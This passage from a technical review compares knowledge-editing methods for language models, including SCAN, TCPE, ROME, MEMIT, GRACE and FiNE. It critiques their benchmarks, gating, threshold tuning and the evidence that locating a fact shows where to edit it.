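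SCAN's lead was smaller on the other two datasets, ZsRE and WikiFactDiff. WikiFactDiff contains real changes in the Wikidata knowledge base between January 2021 and February 2023. With Llama 3.1 8B, SCAN scored 100%, 87.5% and 89.1% on WikiFactDiff, compared with 84.3%, 73.6% and 92.2% for MELO. MELO had higher locality than SCAN on this dataset in all three larger models.

Liu and colleagues also continued to 3,000 edits and tested the models on six benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). SCAN's scores stayed about the same throughout, while accuracy with RECT and MEMIT fell toward zero after 2,000 edits.

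### What the gate contributes

An editor with a gate has a large advantage on benchmarks of general ability. A GSM8K question probably has little in common with the circuit for the Eiffel Tower, so the gate should stay closed and the original model should answer. Even a version of SCAN that wrote useless edits would pass this test if its gate stayed closed on unrelated questions. The result shows that the gate rarely opens on such questions, or at least that the edits rarely do harm when it does, but it doesn't show that the edits would be harmless without the gate.

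SCAN's perfect reliability after 1,000 edits also follows largely from its design. An edit prompt has a Jaccard score of 1 with its own stored set, and the vectors for that edit have not changed since SCAN trained them. GRACE also keeps its edits separate and has the same perfect score in the table. With ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, a later edit can damage an earlier one because both are stored in the same weights.

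We can estimate how much of the other two scores comes from the gate by using an overlap test that Liu and colleagues ran on the first 1,000 CounterFact cases. The test used the gate's threshold without editing the model. The table compares its results for features at the subject's last token with SCAN's scores after 1,000 edits.

| Model | Rephrasings above threshold | Generalization | Locality prompts below threshold | Locality |
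|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.8% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 93.0% |

In both models, locality is almost identical to the share of locality prompts on which the gate should stay closed. The simplest explanation is that nearly every mistaken opening changes the answer. If the edit were selective, the model would keep its original answers for some neighboring subjects even with the gate open, and locality would be higher than the gate's accuracy. False matches with other stored edits could hide some selectivity, because the overlap test compared each prompt with only one edit. But the table shows no evidence that choosing features from the circuit makes the edit more selective once the gate is open.

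Generalization is a better measure of the edit's quality. If both tests used the same rephrasings, the edited model gave the new answer on about 95% of the ones that opened the gate in Gemma 2 2B and 99% in Qwen3-8B. So the added units reliably produce the new answer when SCAN applies them.

GRACE and MELO also have gates, which makes them fairer comparisons than AlphaEdit or MEMIT, but the results depend heavily on how easily each gate opens. In GRACE, a new vector counts as a match if it falls within a set radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues explain that a larger radius makes edits more general but interferes more with unrelated inputs. Liu and colleagues used a radius of 1 in all three models. Locality was near 100% and generalization near zero, so that radius was probably far too small for CounterFact. A fair comparison would try several values and report the best balance between generalization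 and locality.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, also found that GRACE's gate rarely opened on rephrasings, and GRACE scored zero on 147 CounterFact cases in GPT-J. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Singh ran GRACE through the same software library that Liu and colleagues took their recommended settings from.

GRACE may also use the wrong token position. For models like these, Hartvigsen and colleagues replace the vector at the prompt's final token, where a rephrasing can easily change the model's internal state. SCAN compares features at the subject's last token, where rephrasings differ less. A version of GRACE that measured distance at "Tower" would test whether SCAN's advantage comes from the circuit or from the token position.

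The comparison omits WISE, a stronger editor with a gate. WISE stores edits in a side copy of an MLP layer, and the gate controls whether each prompt uses the copy. In Singh's tests on CounterFact, WISE had 100% reliability, 86% generalization and 100% locality after 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are close to SCAN's, although the models and scoring rules differ. But WISE reached only 67% in a test of direct edits on GPT-J, so its Qwen result doesn't show that it would beat SCAN in general.

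The comparison with weight editors is even harder to interpret. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8 in all three models, and RECT edited only layer 4, while SCAN could use every layer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both ran for 25 steps, but AlphaEdit used a learning rate of 0.001 compared with MEMIT's 0.5, which may have left some of AlphaEdit's new answers only partly learned. The experiment also applied edits in sequence, whereas MEMIT is meant to write thousands of facts at once. In a separate sequential test on GPT-J, Singh found that MEMIT kept all its edits and its full locality at every recorded checkpoint, while ROME had failed completely by 25 edits. MEMIT's collapse in the comparison with SCAN may therefore depend on the model, the number of edits or the settings.

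Like SCAN, some other editors change small parts of a model. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures which neurons matter for an edit and changes only those, and *MicroEdit* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) edits through a small number of sparse autoencoder features. Comparing SCAN with these methods would show more about the value of transcoder circuits than comparing it with fine-tuning.

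The most important missing experiment would change only how SCAN chooses its features. The preprint compares the overlap between circuits under several selection rules, but it doesn't report editing scores with random features or with the most active features at "Tower". The test would have to keep the gate the same, because choosing different features would otherwise change both where SCAN writes and when it applies the edit. Based on the calculation above, I expect the most active features to do almost as well, since an added unit needs only an encoder vector that responds to the subject.

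### Another fact about the same subject

A gate that detects only the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, can do well on CounterFact's locality prompts because they all change the subject. Prompts that keep the subject and change the relation, such as "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", are harder. An edit to relation $r_\varepsilon$ of subject $s_\varepsilon$ should leave the model's answers about $s_\varepsilon$ unchanged for every relation $r \neq r_\varepsilon$. *UniEdit* (2025), a knowledge-editing benchmark, calls this requirement subject specificity.

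*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) shows how much this changes the result. Zhang and Huang tested a simple gate that opens whenever a prompt contains the edited subject's name. It correctly stayed closed on 98% of CounterFact's locality prompts, a higher share than SCAN's gate did in the overlap test. In their version of ZsRE, the locality prompts keep the subject and ask about another relation, and the gate wrongly opened on all of them. A gate that also compared the words for the relation correctly stayed closed on 91% of those prompts.

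SCAN's ZsRE scores don't test this, because Liu and colleagues measured locality with unrelated questions. A gate can easily achieve near-perfect locality on such questions, and GRACE scored 100% in all three models.

If SCAN's gate opens on "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", SCAN adds exactly the same vectors at "Tower" as it does on the edited prompt. Only the words after "Tower" can then keep the model from answering "Rome". They may do so if the vectors specifically encode a location, but there is no reason to expect vectors trained only on the location prompt to be that specific.

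Pruning could keep the gate closed. If the city and the designer depend on different features at "Tower", the overlap between the pruned circuits could fall below 0.25. Pruning might also help a graph do better than name matching. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower but the question is about something else, the tower's features should have little influence on the answer and be pruned. Zhang and Huang's name-matching gate was right on only 79% of prompts in a harder test set with such distractions, though a small neural network that compares words reached about 99%.

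Weight editors also have trouble with these prompts. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-J wrongly gave the new object in more than half of test cases where the edited subject appeared in the text. On questions about another relation, the new object had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the correct answer. SCAN might do better than ROME on such questions, but we can't tell from its published scores.

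*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) finds that when ROME or MEMIT edits the same subject again, the new edit damages the earlier one more than an edit to a different subject does. SCAN stores its edits separately, so a new one can't overwrite an old one. But if it holds one edit for the tower's city and another for its designer, both stored sets may pass the threshold on the same prompt, and the gate has to apply the right one.

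Keeping the gate closed for every other relation would also be wrong. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should say that the tower is in Italy, but its answer about who designed it should stay the same. RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both kinds of question, is difficult for all the editors that Singh tried. The best result on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.44, from retrieving the edited fact and putting it in the prompt. INLAY, Singh's editor with a gate, scored 0.29, and AlphaEdit scored 0.17. Singh says the open problem for INLAY's gate is handling prompts that have the same subject as the edit but a different relation.

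### A graph for every prompt

Most editors do their heavy computation once, when they make the edit. SCAN also has to build a graph for every prompt it receives, including the many that no edit applies to. If each graph takes 30 seconds, which is within the range Hanna and Ameisen reported for the Qwen3 models, testing 1,000 edits on one edit prompt, one rephrasing and one locality prompt each would take 25 hours.

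Most of the compute goes to running a separate backward pass for each target node, although *circuit-tracer* can batch these passes. SCAN's settings allow up to 8,192 nodes, or 32 batches at the library's default size of 256. The number of active features also grows in proportion to prompt length, so a question at the end of a long document takes far more compute than a one-line CounterFact prompt. The library's developers recommend at least 15 GB of graphics memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

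A graph also explains the prediction of only one token. A chatbot may write two paragraphs before it mentions where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the circuit for its first word may not contain the relevant features. SCAN would then have to recheck the gate as the answer progresses, computing another graph each time.

*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) describes a gate that takes less compute because it needs no transcoder and no backward pass. The editor also keeps the model frozen and trains a separate module for each edit. To choose a module, it compares the new prompt's internal vector at one layer with the stored vectors and applies the module with the closest match if the cosine similarity is high enough. It still picks the right module for most rephrasings after large-scale editing.

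A gate could also compare the transcoder features active at "Tower" without using the graph. Computing these features requires only an ordinary run of the model and the transcoders' encoders. Such a gate would lack information about which features influence the answer, so it would probably do worse on questions about the tower's designer. But if it did as well as SCAN's gate on rephrasings and neighboring subjects, the graph would be unnecessary for the results that Liu and colleagues report.

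## Choosing edit sites by activation alone: TCPE

An editor could do without the attribution graph if activation alone were enough to pick good edit sites. In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) chose sites by activation alone, using a method called TCPE (TransCoder-based Precise Editing). TCPE replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder, computes ROME's rank-one update for the transcoder's decoder, and applies that update only to features that are active enough on the prompt being corrected.

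### A rank-one update on part of the decoder

TCPE treats the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ as ROME treats an MLP layer's output matrix. The key $k_*$ now lists the activations of the transcoder's features at the last token of the subject, and the value $v_*$ is again an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME's update for the decoder is

$$\Delta W = (v_* - W_{dec}k_*)\,q^{\top}, \qquad q = \frac{C^{-1}k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

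where $C$ records which features tend to be active together. TCPE adds column $m$ of this update to the decoder only if feature $m$ passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$W'_{dec}[:,m] = W_{dec}[:,m] + \Delta W[:,m] \quad \text{if } (k_*)_m > \tau$$

All the other columns stay as they were.

On any prompt, feature $m$ contributes its activation times $q_m$ as a share of the intended change. The table shows three invented features.

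| Feature | $q_m$ | Activation on the edit prompt | Share of the change | Activation on another prompt | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | | −0.1 |

With a threshold of zero, TCPE leaves out only feature 3. The edit prompt still gets the whole change, because feature 3 contributed nothing there. The other prompt now gets 0.2 of the change instead of −0.1, so in this case leaving out feature 3 makes the side effect larger. A threshold of 0.6 would also drop feature 2 and weaken the edit to 0.8 of its intended strength.

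ROME gives feature 3 a negative weight to cancel part of the effect of feature 1, which is often active at the same time. Of all updates that reach $v_*$, ROME's full update disturbs the layer's outputs least on the text used to estimate $C$. The restricted update also reaches $v_*$ when the threshold is zero, so it disturbs those outputs at least as much. Its advantage is that it leaves the output exactly unchanged for any token that activates none of the chosen features. Experiments are needed to determine whether this benefit outweighs the lost cancellation.

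Xue and colleagues worked mainly with CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, a model for programming tasks, and replaced its layer 19. One of their corrections makes the model write `cast(int)str.length()` instead of `str.length()` when it translates Java into D, a less common language. A string's length is an ordinary integer in Java but has a different type in D, and the D compiler does not convert it to an integer without an explicit cast, which CodeLlama often leaves out.

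They report that 57 of the transcoder's 16,384 features, or 0.348%, were active for this correction. Their appendix gives 57 for an error in declaring arrays and 30 for the string-length error, so they may have mixed up the two in the main text. With either count, fewer than one feature in 200 is a candidate for the edit.

### Are these features more specific than neurons?

For the string-length error, the ten most active features responded to text such as "str", "string" and ".length". Ten randomly chosen inactive features responded to "if", ";" and similar tokens. This result is weaker than it seems, because the correction prompt ends in "str.length" and any feature active there has to respond to something in that text.

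Xue and colleagues provide better evidence by repeating Dunefsky and colleagues' blind comparison, this time with 50 transcoder features and 50 of the MLP layer's own neurons.

| | Clear pattern | Possible pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 33 | 8 | 9 |
| MLP neurons | 4 | 5 | 41 |

The difference is far too large to be chance. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It counts a feature as a neuron when its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. If CodeLlama's transcoder contains many such features, an editor could find some of the same sites among the original neurons without training a transcoder.

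Xue and colleagues also checked whether different errors activate different features. They wrote five corrections for each of eight error types, listed the active features for each type, and divided the number of distinct features by the eight lists' total length. The ratio would be 1 if no two types shared a feature and 1/8 if all eight lists were the same. It was 0.44 for the transcoder and 0.16 for the MLP layer.

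Part of this gap comes from counting every positive activation, however small. By that measure, about half of the layer's 11,008 neurons were active on an average correction, so overlap between the lists was almost inevitable. Counting only the strongest neurons would be a fairer comparison, because an editor could restrict ROME to those as well.

### KECode: 600 Java functions translated into D

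To test their editor, Xue's group built KECode, a benchmark that scores translations by running them. It contains 600 Java functions, each with ten tests written in D. Similarity to a reference translation would be a poor measure for code, since one wrong character can stop a program from compiling.

The model first translated all 600 functions, and the benchmark grouped the compilation failures by the wording of the compiler's error message. Four groups made up about 58% of the failures: C-style array declarations, string lengths, C-style type conversions and undefined names. The researchers wrote corrections for these four kinds of error into the model and had it translate all 600 functions again.

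The table's last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures and the share of correct translations that Xue and colleagues report each method broke. LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights. The few-shot method shows the model corrected examples in the prompt without changing any weights.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Translations fixed | Translations broken |
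|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 57.5% | 57.3% | 55 | 56 |
| MEMIT | 57.5% | 47.2% | 15 | 77 |
| LoRA | 57.5% | 60.3% | 53 | 36 |
| Few-shot | 57.5% | 61.3% | 32 | 9 |
| TCPE, 11,008 features | 57.8% | 63.0% | 52 | 21 |
| TCPE, 16,384 features | 58.3% | 64.0% | 58 | 24 |
| TCPE, 32,768 features | 58.2% | 64.0% | 55 | 20 |

Replacing the layer with the transcoder adds five correct translations before any edit, so TCPE starts from a slightly higher accuracy than the original model. The paper's abstract includes those five in its reported gain of 39 correct translations, from 57.5% to 64.0%.

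ROME and TCPE fixed almost the same number of translations, but TCPE did better overall because it broke only 24, compared with 56 for ROME. This fits the idea that sparse features keep an edit from affecting unrelated code. Xue and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons cause ROME's side effects.

The smallest transcoder has exactly as many features as the MLP layer has neurons. Its net gain was 31 translations, compared with 34 and 35 for the wider ones, so extra width doesn't explain the difference between the two editors. The cause could be the sparse features, the restriction to active ones, or the editors' settings, which also differed.

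### Why updating inactive features has to fail

Xue and colleagues tried to show that active features carry the knowledge by applying the update only to inactive ones. In the transcoder with 16,384 features, they changed the 16,237 columns whose features were inactive on every correction. The edit fixed 2 of the 140 translations with the targeted errors, and overall accuracy rose from 58.3% to 58.5%. They take this to mean that inactive features contribute little to storing the correction.

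But the experiment could not have turned out otherwise. A decoder column affects the output only after multiplication by its feature's activation:

$$\sum_{m \notin S} z_m\,\Delta W[:,m] = 0 \quad \text{if } z_m = 0 \text{ for every } m \notin S$$

where $S$ is the set of active features. On the prompt that the edit is meant to correct, the layer returns exactly what it returned before, however large the changes to the inactive columns are. The same would happen in a transcoder with random weights that stored no knowledge at all. The few translations that did change must have contained other tokens on which some of these features were active.

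A second version of the test also changed 78 weakly active features (activations of at most 0.1) and fixed 10 of the 140 targeted translations. These features can affect the output, so the result wasn't guaranteed in the same way, but the formula still makes it more likely. A feature's share of the change is its activation times $q_m$, and $q_m$ tends to be larger for more active features. If features were uncorrelated and equally common, the share would grow with the square of the activation, so a feature at 0.1 would contribute a hundredth as much as one at 1. The weak features probably failed because the update assigned them only a small part of the change.

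A more informative test would scale up the update until the weak features alone produced the full $v_*$, which any set of active features can do on the correction prompt. If this edit carried over to fewer programs than an edit to strongly active features, or broke more of them, that would be evidence that strongly active features are better places to edit, but not evidence of where the model had stored anything.

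### The threshold and the tasks that chose it

The threshold made a considerable difference to the result. Xue and colleagues tried these values:

| Threshold | Features changed (of 16,384) | Accuracy | Features changed (of 32,768) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34 | 61.5% | 39 | 63.0% |
| 0.15 | 42 | 62.5% | 51 | 63.3% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 64.0% | 70 | 63.8% |
| 0.08 | 78 | 62.2% | 92 | 64.0% |
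| 0.05 | 98 | 62.3% | 122 | 62.0% |
| 0.01 | 135 | 62.0% | 181 | 61.5% |
| 0 | 147 | 61.8% | 197 | 61.5% |

The figures for TCPE in the main comparison match the best row for each transcoder, and these rows come from the same 600 tasks, so part of the reported gain may come from a lucky choice of threshold. In the smaller transcoder, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.08 added nine features and lost eleven correct translations, while thresholds above 0.1 and below 0.08 gave results between those two. The two transcoders gained 34 and 35 translations at their best thresholds, but only 21 and 20 with every active feature included. Showing the model examples in the prompt gained 23.

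Site selection doesn't explain all of TCPE's advantage, because even the worst threshold ended above LoRA and well above ROME. The methods also ran with different settings. ROME used its default learning rate of 0.5 and averaged over 20 random prefixes. TCPE used learning rates of 0.05 and 0.005, a single prefix, five times as much text to estimate $C$, and early stopping. The lower learning rates and early stopping could by themselves have produced a gentler edit that broke fewer programs.

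Xue and colleagues do not report two runs that would separate these explanations. Running ROME with TCPE's settings on the original MLP layer would show how much the settings contribute, and applying an unrestricted ROME update to the transcoder would show what the choice of features adds.

The corrections probably came from the tasks used for the evaluation. Each one starts from a failed Java-to-D translation that the researchers repaired by hand, and they don't mention setting any tasks aside. TCPE encodes one correction for each error type, so the four corrections could directly account for at most four of the 58 repaired translations. Tuning on the evaluation tasks is the larger concern. The tasks are public as AIP-Heidelberg's *G4GD*, so others could choose the threshold using half of them and test it on the rest.

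### Facts in CounterFact and ZsRE

An appendix to the paper applies TCPE to ordinary facts in Llama 2 7B, again at layer 19. The table gives the success rate on the edit prompt, then generalization and locality, in percent. PMET is a variant of MEMIT designed to separate the contributions of MLP layers from those of attention.

| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| TCPE | 99.5 / 49.1 / 62.5 | 97.8 / 50.1 / 70.9 |
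| PMET | 99.1 / 51.8 / 58.7 | 96.9 / 57.3 / 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 / 63.1 / 43.3 | 97.2 / 55.9 / 46.1 |
| ROME | 99.5 / 59.7 / 46.9 | 97.7 / 56.5 / 49.7 |

TCPE changed only 30 to 50 features per edit and had the best locality on both datasets, about 16 points above ROME on CounterFact and 21 on ZsRE. It also had the worst generalization on both. Xue and colleagues acknowledge the tradeoff and say they focused on locality.

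With or without a transcoder, an editor can often improve locality by making a weaker change, but it then generalizes less well. The comparison has only one result per editor, so it can't show whether TCPE offers a better tradeoff or just makes weaker edits. Running ROME at several strengths would show whether it can match TCPE's 62.5% locality while still answering more than 49.1% of the rephrasings. Even TCPE changed more than a third of the CounterFact answers that should have stayed the same.

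These scores are far below SCAN's on CounterFact, but the results come from different models and SCAN has a gate, so the gap is only weak evidence about whether circuits choose better features than activation does.

### Replacing the layer to make an edit permanent

After a TCPE edit, the transcoder stays in the model in place of the MLP layer. The correction is part of the weights, so the model needs no stored list of edits, no gate and no graph for each new prompt. Training the transcoder with 16,384 features took 2 hours and 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the same transcoder can support many edits.

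The disadvantage is that the transcoder's reconstruction error becomes part of the model. As soon as the transcoder replaces the original layer, TCPE affects every token, including tokens unrelated to any edit. SCAN keeps the original layer and adds to its output, so it changes nothing when no edit applies.

Replacing a single layer with a transcoder of 16,384 features seems to do little harm to performance on the tasks that Xue and colleagues measured. Accuracy on the Java tasks was between 56.8% and 58.3% with layer 10, 19 or 23 replaced. Individual answers can still change when overall accuracy is similar. Replacing layer 19 reduced the number of translations with the array error from 50 to 39, but increased one rarer syntax error from 4 cases to 12.

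HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a broader test. The model with the transcoder solved 48 problems before the edit and 48 after. The original model solved 47 before editing, 44 after ROME's edit and 25 after PMET's. ROME's drop of three could be chance, but PMET's drop of 22 is clearly damage. All these tests involve code, and the CodeLlama transcoder was trained on 80 million tokens of code, so the results don't show how well the changed model handles ordinary prose.

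An editor could probably make the same kind of edit permanent without removing the MLP layer. As with SCAN, each edited feature amounts to an extra hidden unit, so the main result would need 69 additional units beside the original layer. The model would then keep everything the transcoder fails to reproduce. The value $v_*$ would need to be recomputed with the original layer in place, and nobody has reported testing this approach.

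Xue and colleagues describe TCPE as a tool for understanding edits, not as a practical way to make many of them. They haven't examined the effects of repeated edits. Because TCPE has no gate, each correction also changes the output wherever its features are active, so these effects could build up much as they do with ROME.

### How much is left for a circuit to do

The string-length correction on its own is the clearest case for choosing edit sites by activation. With a threshold of 0.08, it changed 17 features and reduced the number of translations with that error from 52 to 8. Total accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.8%, a net gain of 21 translations, and only five translations that had been correct became wrong. Even allowing for a favorable threshold, a correction taken from one piece of code worked on many other programs, without anyone tracing which features produced the original mistake.

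TCPE's update also uses little of the information that a graph would supply. As with SCAN, what the edit adds to a feature does not depend on what that feature promoted before the edit.

Choosing features by activation alone does not solve the earlier problem of two facts about one subject. TCPE would choose the same features at "Tower" whether the edit was to the tower's city or its designer, and after an edit to the city, it would add the same vector when the model is asked about the designer. A graph might separate the features used for each fact.

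TCPE doesn't choose its layer by activation either. Xue and colleagues edit layer 19 partly because they adapted causal tracing to code, adding noise to one token at a time, and found that middle layers mattered most. They don't trace individual features. An experiment could test whether doing so would help by keeping the layer, token and update strength fixed and comparing edits to equal numbers of features chosen by activation and by influence.

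## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

SCAN chooses features by their influence and TCPE by their activation, but their developers didn't compare these choices with each other, or with chance, using the same editor. Without such a comparison, the case for taking edit sites from a circuit depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The circuit contains the parts of the model that produce the old answer.
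2. Changing only those parts is enough to make the model give the new answer.
3. An edit that changes fewer parts does less damage to the model's other knowledge.

Most experiments that bear on these premises use layers, attention heads, neurons or single weights, so they test transcoder circuits only indirectly.

### Producing an answer and storing a fact

There is good evidence that circuits contain parts of the model that produce the old answer, since clamping a group of features often changes the answer as the graph predicts. The graph may miss other parts because of error nodes and frozen attention patterns, but the features it includes usually affect the answer.

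The circuit doesn't necessarily show where the model stores the fact, because some features help produce the answer without storing the fact. For example, a feature that makes the model name a city helps produce "Paris" but holds no information about the Eiffel Tower. The circuit also describes only one prompt, and the model may use a different circuit for the same fact in a yes-or-no question.

Researchers have often checked where a fact is located by editing the model there and treating success as confirmation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the edit needs that site at all, or whether another site would work better.

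In one experiment, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that other sites worked just as well, though it tested truthfulness in general, not a single fact. For each of 24 randomly drawn attention heads, the researchers searched for the edit that made a model's answers most truthful and informative. Five of these heads, each edited alone, worked as well as an edit to 16 heads. None of the five had high probing accuracy, which measures how well a simple classifier can read truthfulness from a head. If about one random site in five works, a successful edit at a chosen site is weak evidence for the method that chose it.

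### Tracing results and edit success in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across many facts, causal tracing pointed to roughly the layers where ROME worked best. Hase and colleagues tested whether this also holds for individual facts. If this holds and tracing locates one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, ROME should work better at layer 5 for the first and at layer 17 for the second.

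They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by the share of the possible gain it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

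If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.98, the score is 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The table shows how much of the variation in this score is explained by the edited layer, by the tracing result, and by both together. It also gives results for similar scores on rephrasings and neighboring subjects.

| Predictor | Edit prompt | Rephrasings | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
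| Edited layer | 94.7% | 27.9% | 1.1% |
| Tracing result | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% | 1.5% |

For the edit prompt, considering the tracing result as well as the layer improved the prediction of edit success by only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

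The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. Rephrasings are a better test because the layer explains less than a third of the variation in their scores, yet tracing still added only 2.4 points. ROME's success at almost every layer therefore doesn't fully explain the weak link between tracing and edit success.

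Facts spread over many layers could also make the comparison less clear, because any layer would be partly right. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the roughly 10% of facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing again added almost nothing, raising the predicted share from 92.7% to 92.9%. They reached the same conclusion with ZsRE, GPT-2 XL, and a localization method that sets internal vectors to zero instead of restoring them.

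They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing, in four ways:

- making the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject;
- lowering the probability of the correct answer, to erase the fact;
- raising the probability of the correct answer further;
- leaving the noise on the subject and making the model give the correct answer anyway.

They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Tracing contributed most, 3.2 points, when they fine-tuned five layers to make the model answer correctly despite the noise. That task has little practical use, but it is the closest to what tracing measures. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasing a fact, the task where one might expect location to matter most.

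### How an edit can override the old answer

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit can change the answer without changing the computation that produced the old one. Suppose all the information the model recalls in layers 5 to 9 contributes −6 to the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris" at the final token. An edit in layer 17 that contributes +8 brings the difference to +2, so the model answers "Rome" even though the recalled information still contributes −6. An edit in layer 3 could also work, because that layer's output feeds into all later layers.

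Hase and colleagues propose this explanation, which they summarize as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave it as a hypothesis and find it surprising. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect the place where information enters the residual stream to matter.

Yao and colleagues, whose circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, found signs of overriding when they rebuilt circuits after an edit. In one example, the edit was meant to make the model answer "Intel" to a prompt about a controller. Before the edit, a head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" and passed it on. After a ROME edit, the same head passed on "Intel", which ROME had added at the subject's position. When the first MLP layer was fine-tuned instead, that layer wrote "Intel" so strongly that it immediately became the top token and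 dominated the rest of the computation. After either edit, the model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

They conclude that edits may leave the stored fact unchanged and only add a signal to the circuit. The evidence comes from a few examples, but it is consistent with the Circuit-Diff graphs, in which most of the lost features were at the final token rather than at the subject.

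An added signal can also override answers that it should only influence. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked it for the official currency of his home country. The original model could answer this question, but the edited one output "China". The attention head that had extracted the currency now extracted the edited country.

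### Ranking neurons instead of layers

One fair objection is that the experiment on GPT-J used too coarse a map, since causal tracing ranks layers while an attribution graph ranks features. But the explanation that edits override the stored fact also applies to features. An edit can make any active feature in a layer write any vector on the edit prompt, so a finer map can help only if it affects what happens on other prompts.

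FiNE, an editor that selects individual neurons, comes closer to testing this. *Precise Localization of Memories*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2025 conference, describes how it scores each neuron:

$$c_i = a_i\,(u_o \cdot w_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, $w_i$ is its output vector, and $u_o$ is the vector that the model uses to score the old answer. The neuron's score is its direct edge to the answer in an attribution graph, apart from normalization and any later attention layers, and it omits indirect paths. FiNE takes the highest-scoring neurons from all layers except the last few and trains a vector to add to each one's output vector.

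The submission also tests this way of writing the edit on the neurons that Dai and colleagues' method selects. The table gives results for GPT-J on a set of false facts. More than 99% of the set's locality prompts keep the same subject as the edit, so they test whether an edit disturbs other facts about that subject.

| Editor | Edit prompt | Subject under another name | Same subject, other relation |
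|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2% | 74.1% | 37.4% |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| FiNE's write, Dai and colleagues' neurons | 66.6% | 48.2% | 76.8% |
| FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

When the same editing method was applied to both sets, FiNE's neurons gave far better results than those chosen by Dai and colleagues' method. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of where to edit can matter. But Dai and colleagues' method finds only about four neurons per fact, so the two sets may differ in size as well as quality. The comparison also lacks a control set of randomly chosen active neurons. Even if FiNE's neurons are good sites, FiNE finds them without tracing any indirect path, which weakens the case for building a whole graph.

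FiNE may do much better than ROME on questions about another relation because the two methods use different token positions. ROME makes its edit at the subject's last token, which often comes before the relation in the prompt. FiNE selects neurons that are active at the end of the prompt, where their activations can depend on both subject and relation. Transcoder features selected at that position might do equally well, but SCAN discards most of them.

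### Whether location makes an edit last

Another reply is that an edit can succeed almost anywhere, but its location affects how robust it is and what else it changes. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the strongest evidence for this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits at the sites it selects often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their explanation is that methods that score components by their effect on the final answer favor those that extract a fact and put it in the right format, and the model may have other ways to extract the same fact.

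They looked instead for the MLP layers that add facts to the subject's representation, a step they call fact lookup. For a set of athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the model's activations after every layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many different answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first found the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

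They then fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with the same number of trainable parameters for fact lookup, causal tracing and random selection. In one task, they changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models edited at the fact-lookup layers chose the new sport most often, beating the other methods by more than 40%. On CounterFact, these edits also carried over best to rephrasings and did slightly less damage to neighboring subjects. The methods were about equal when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf.

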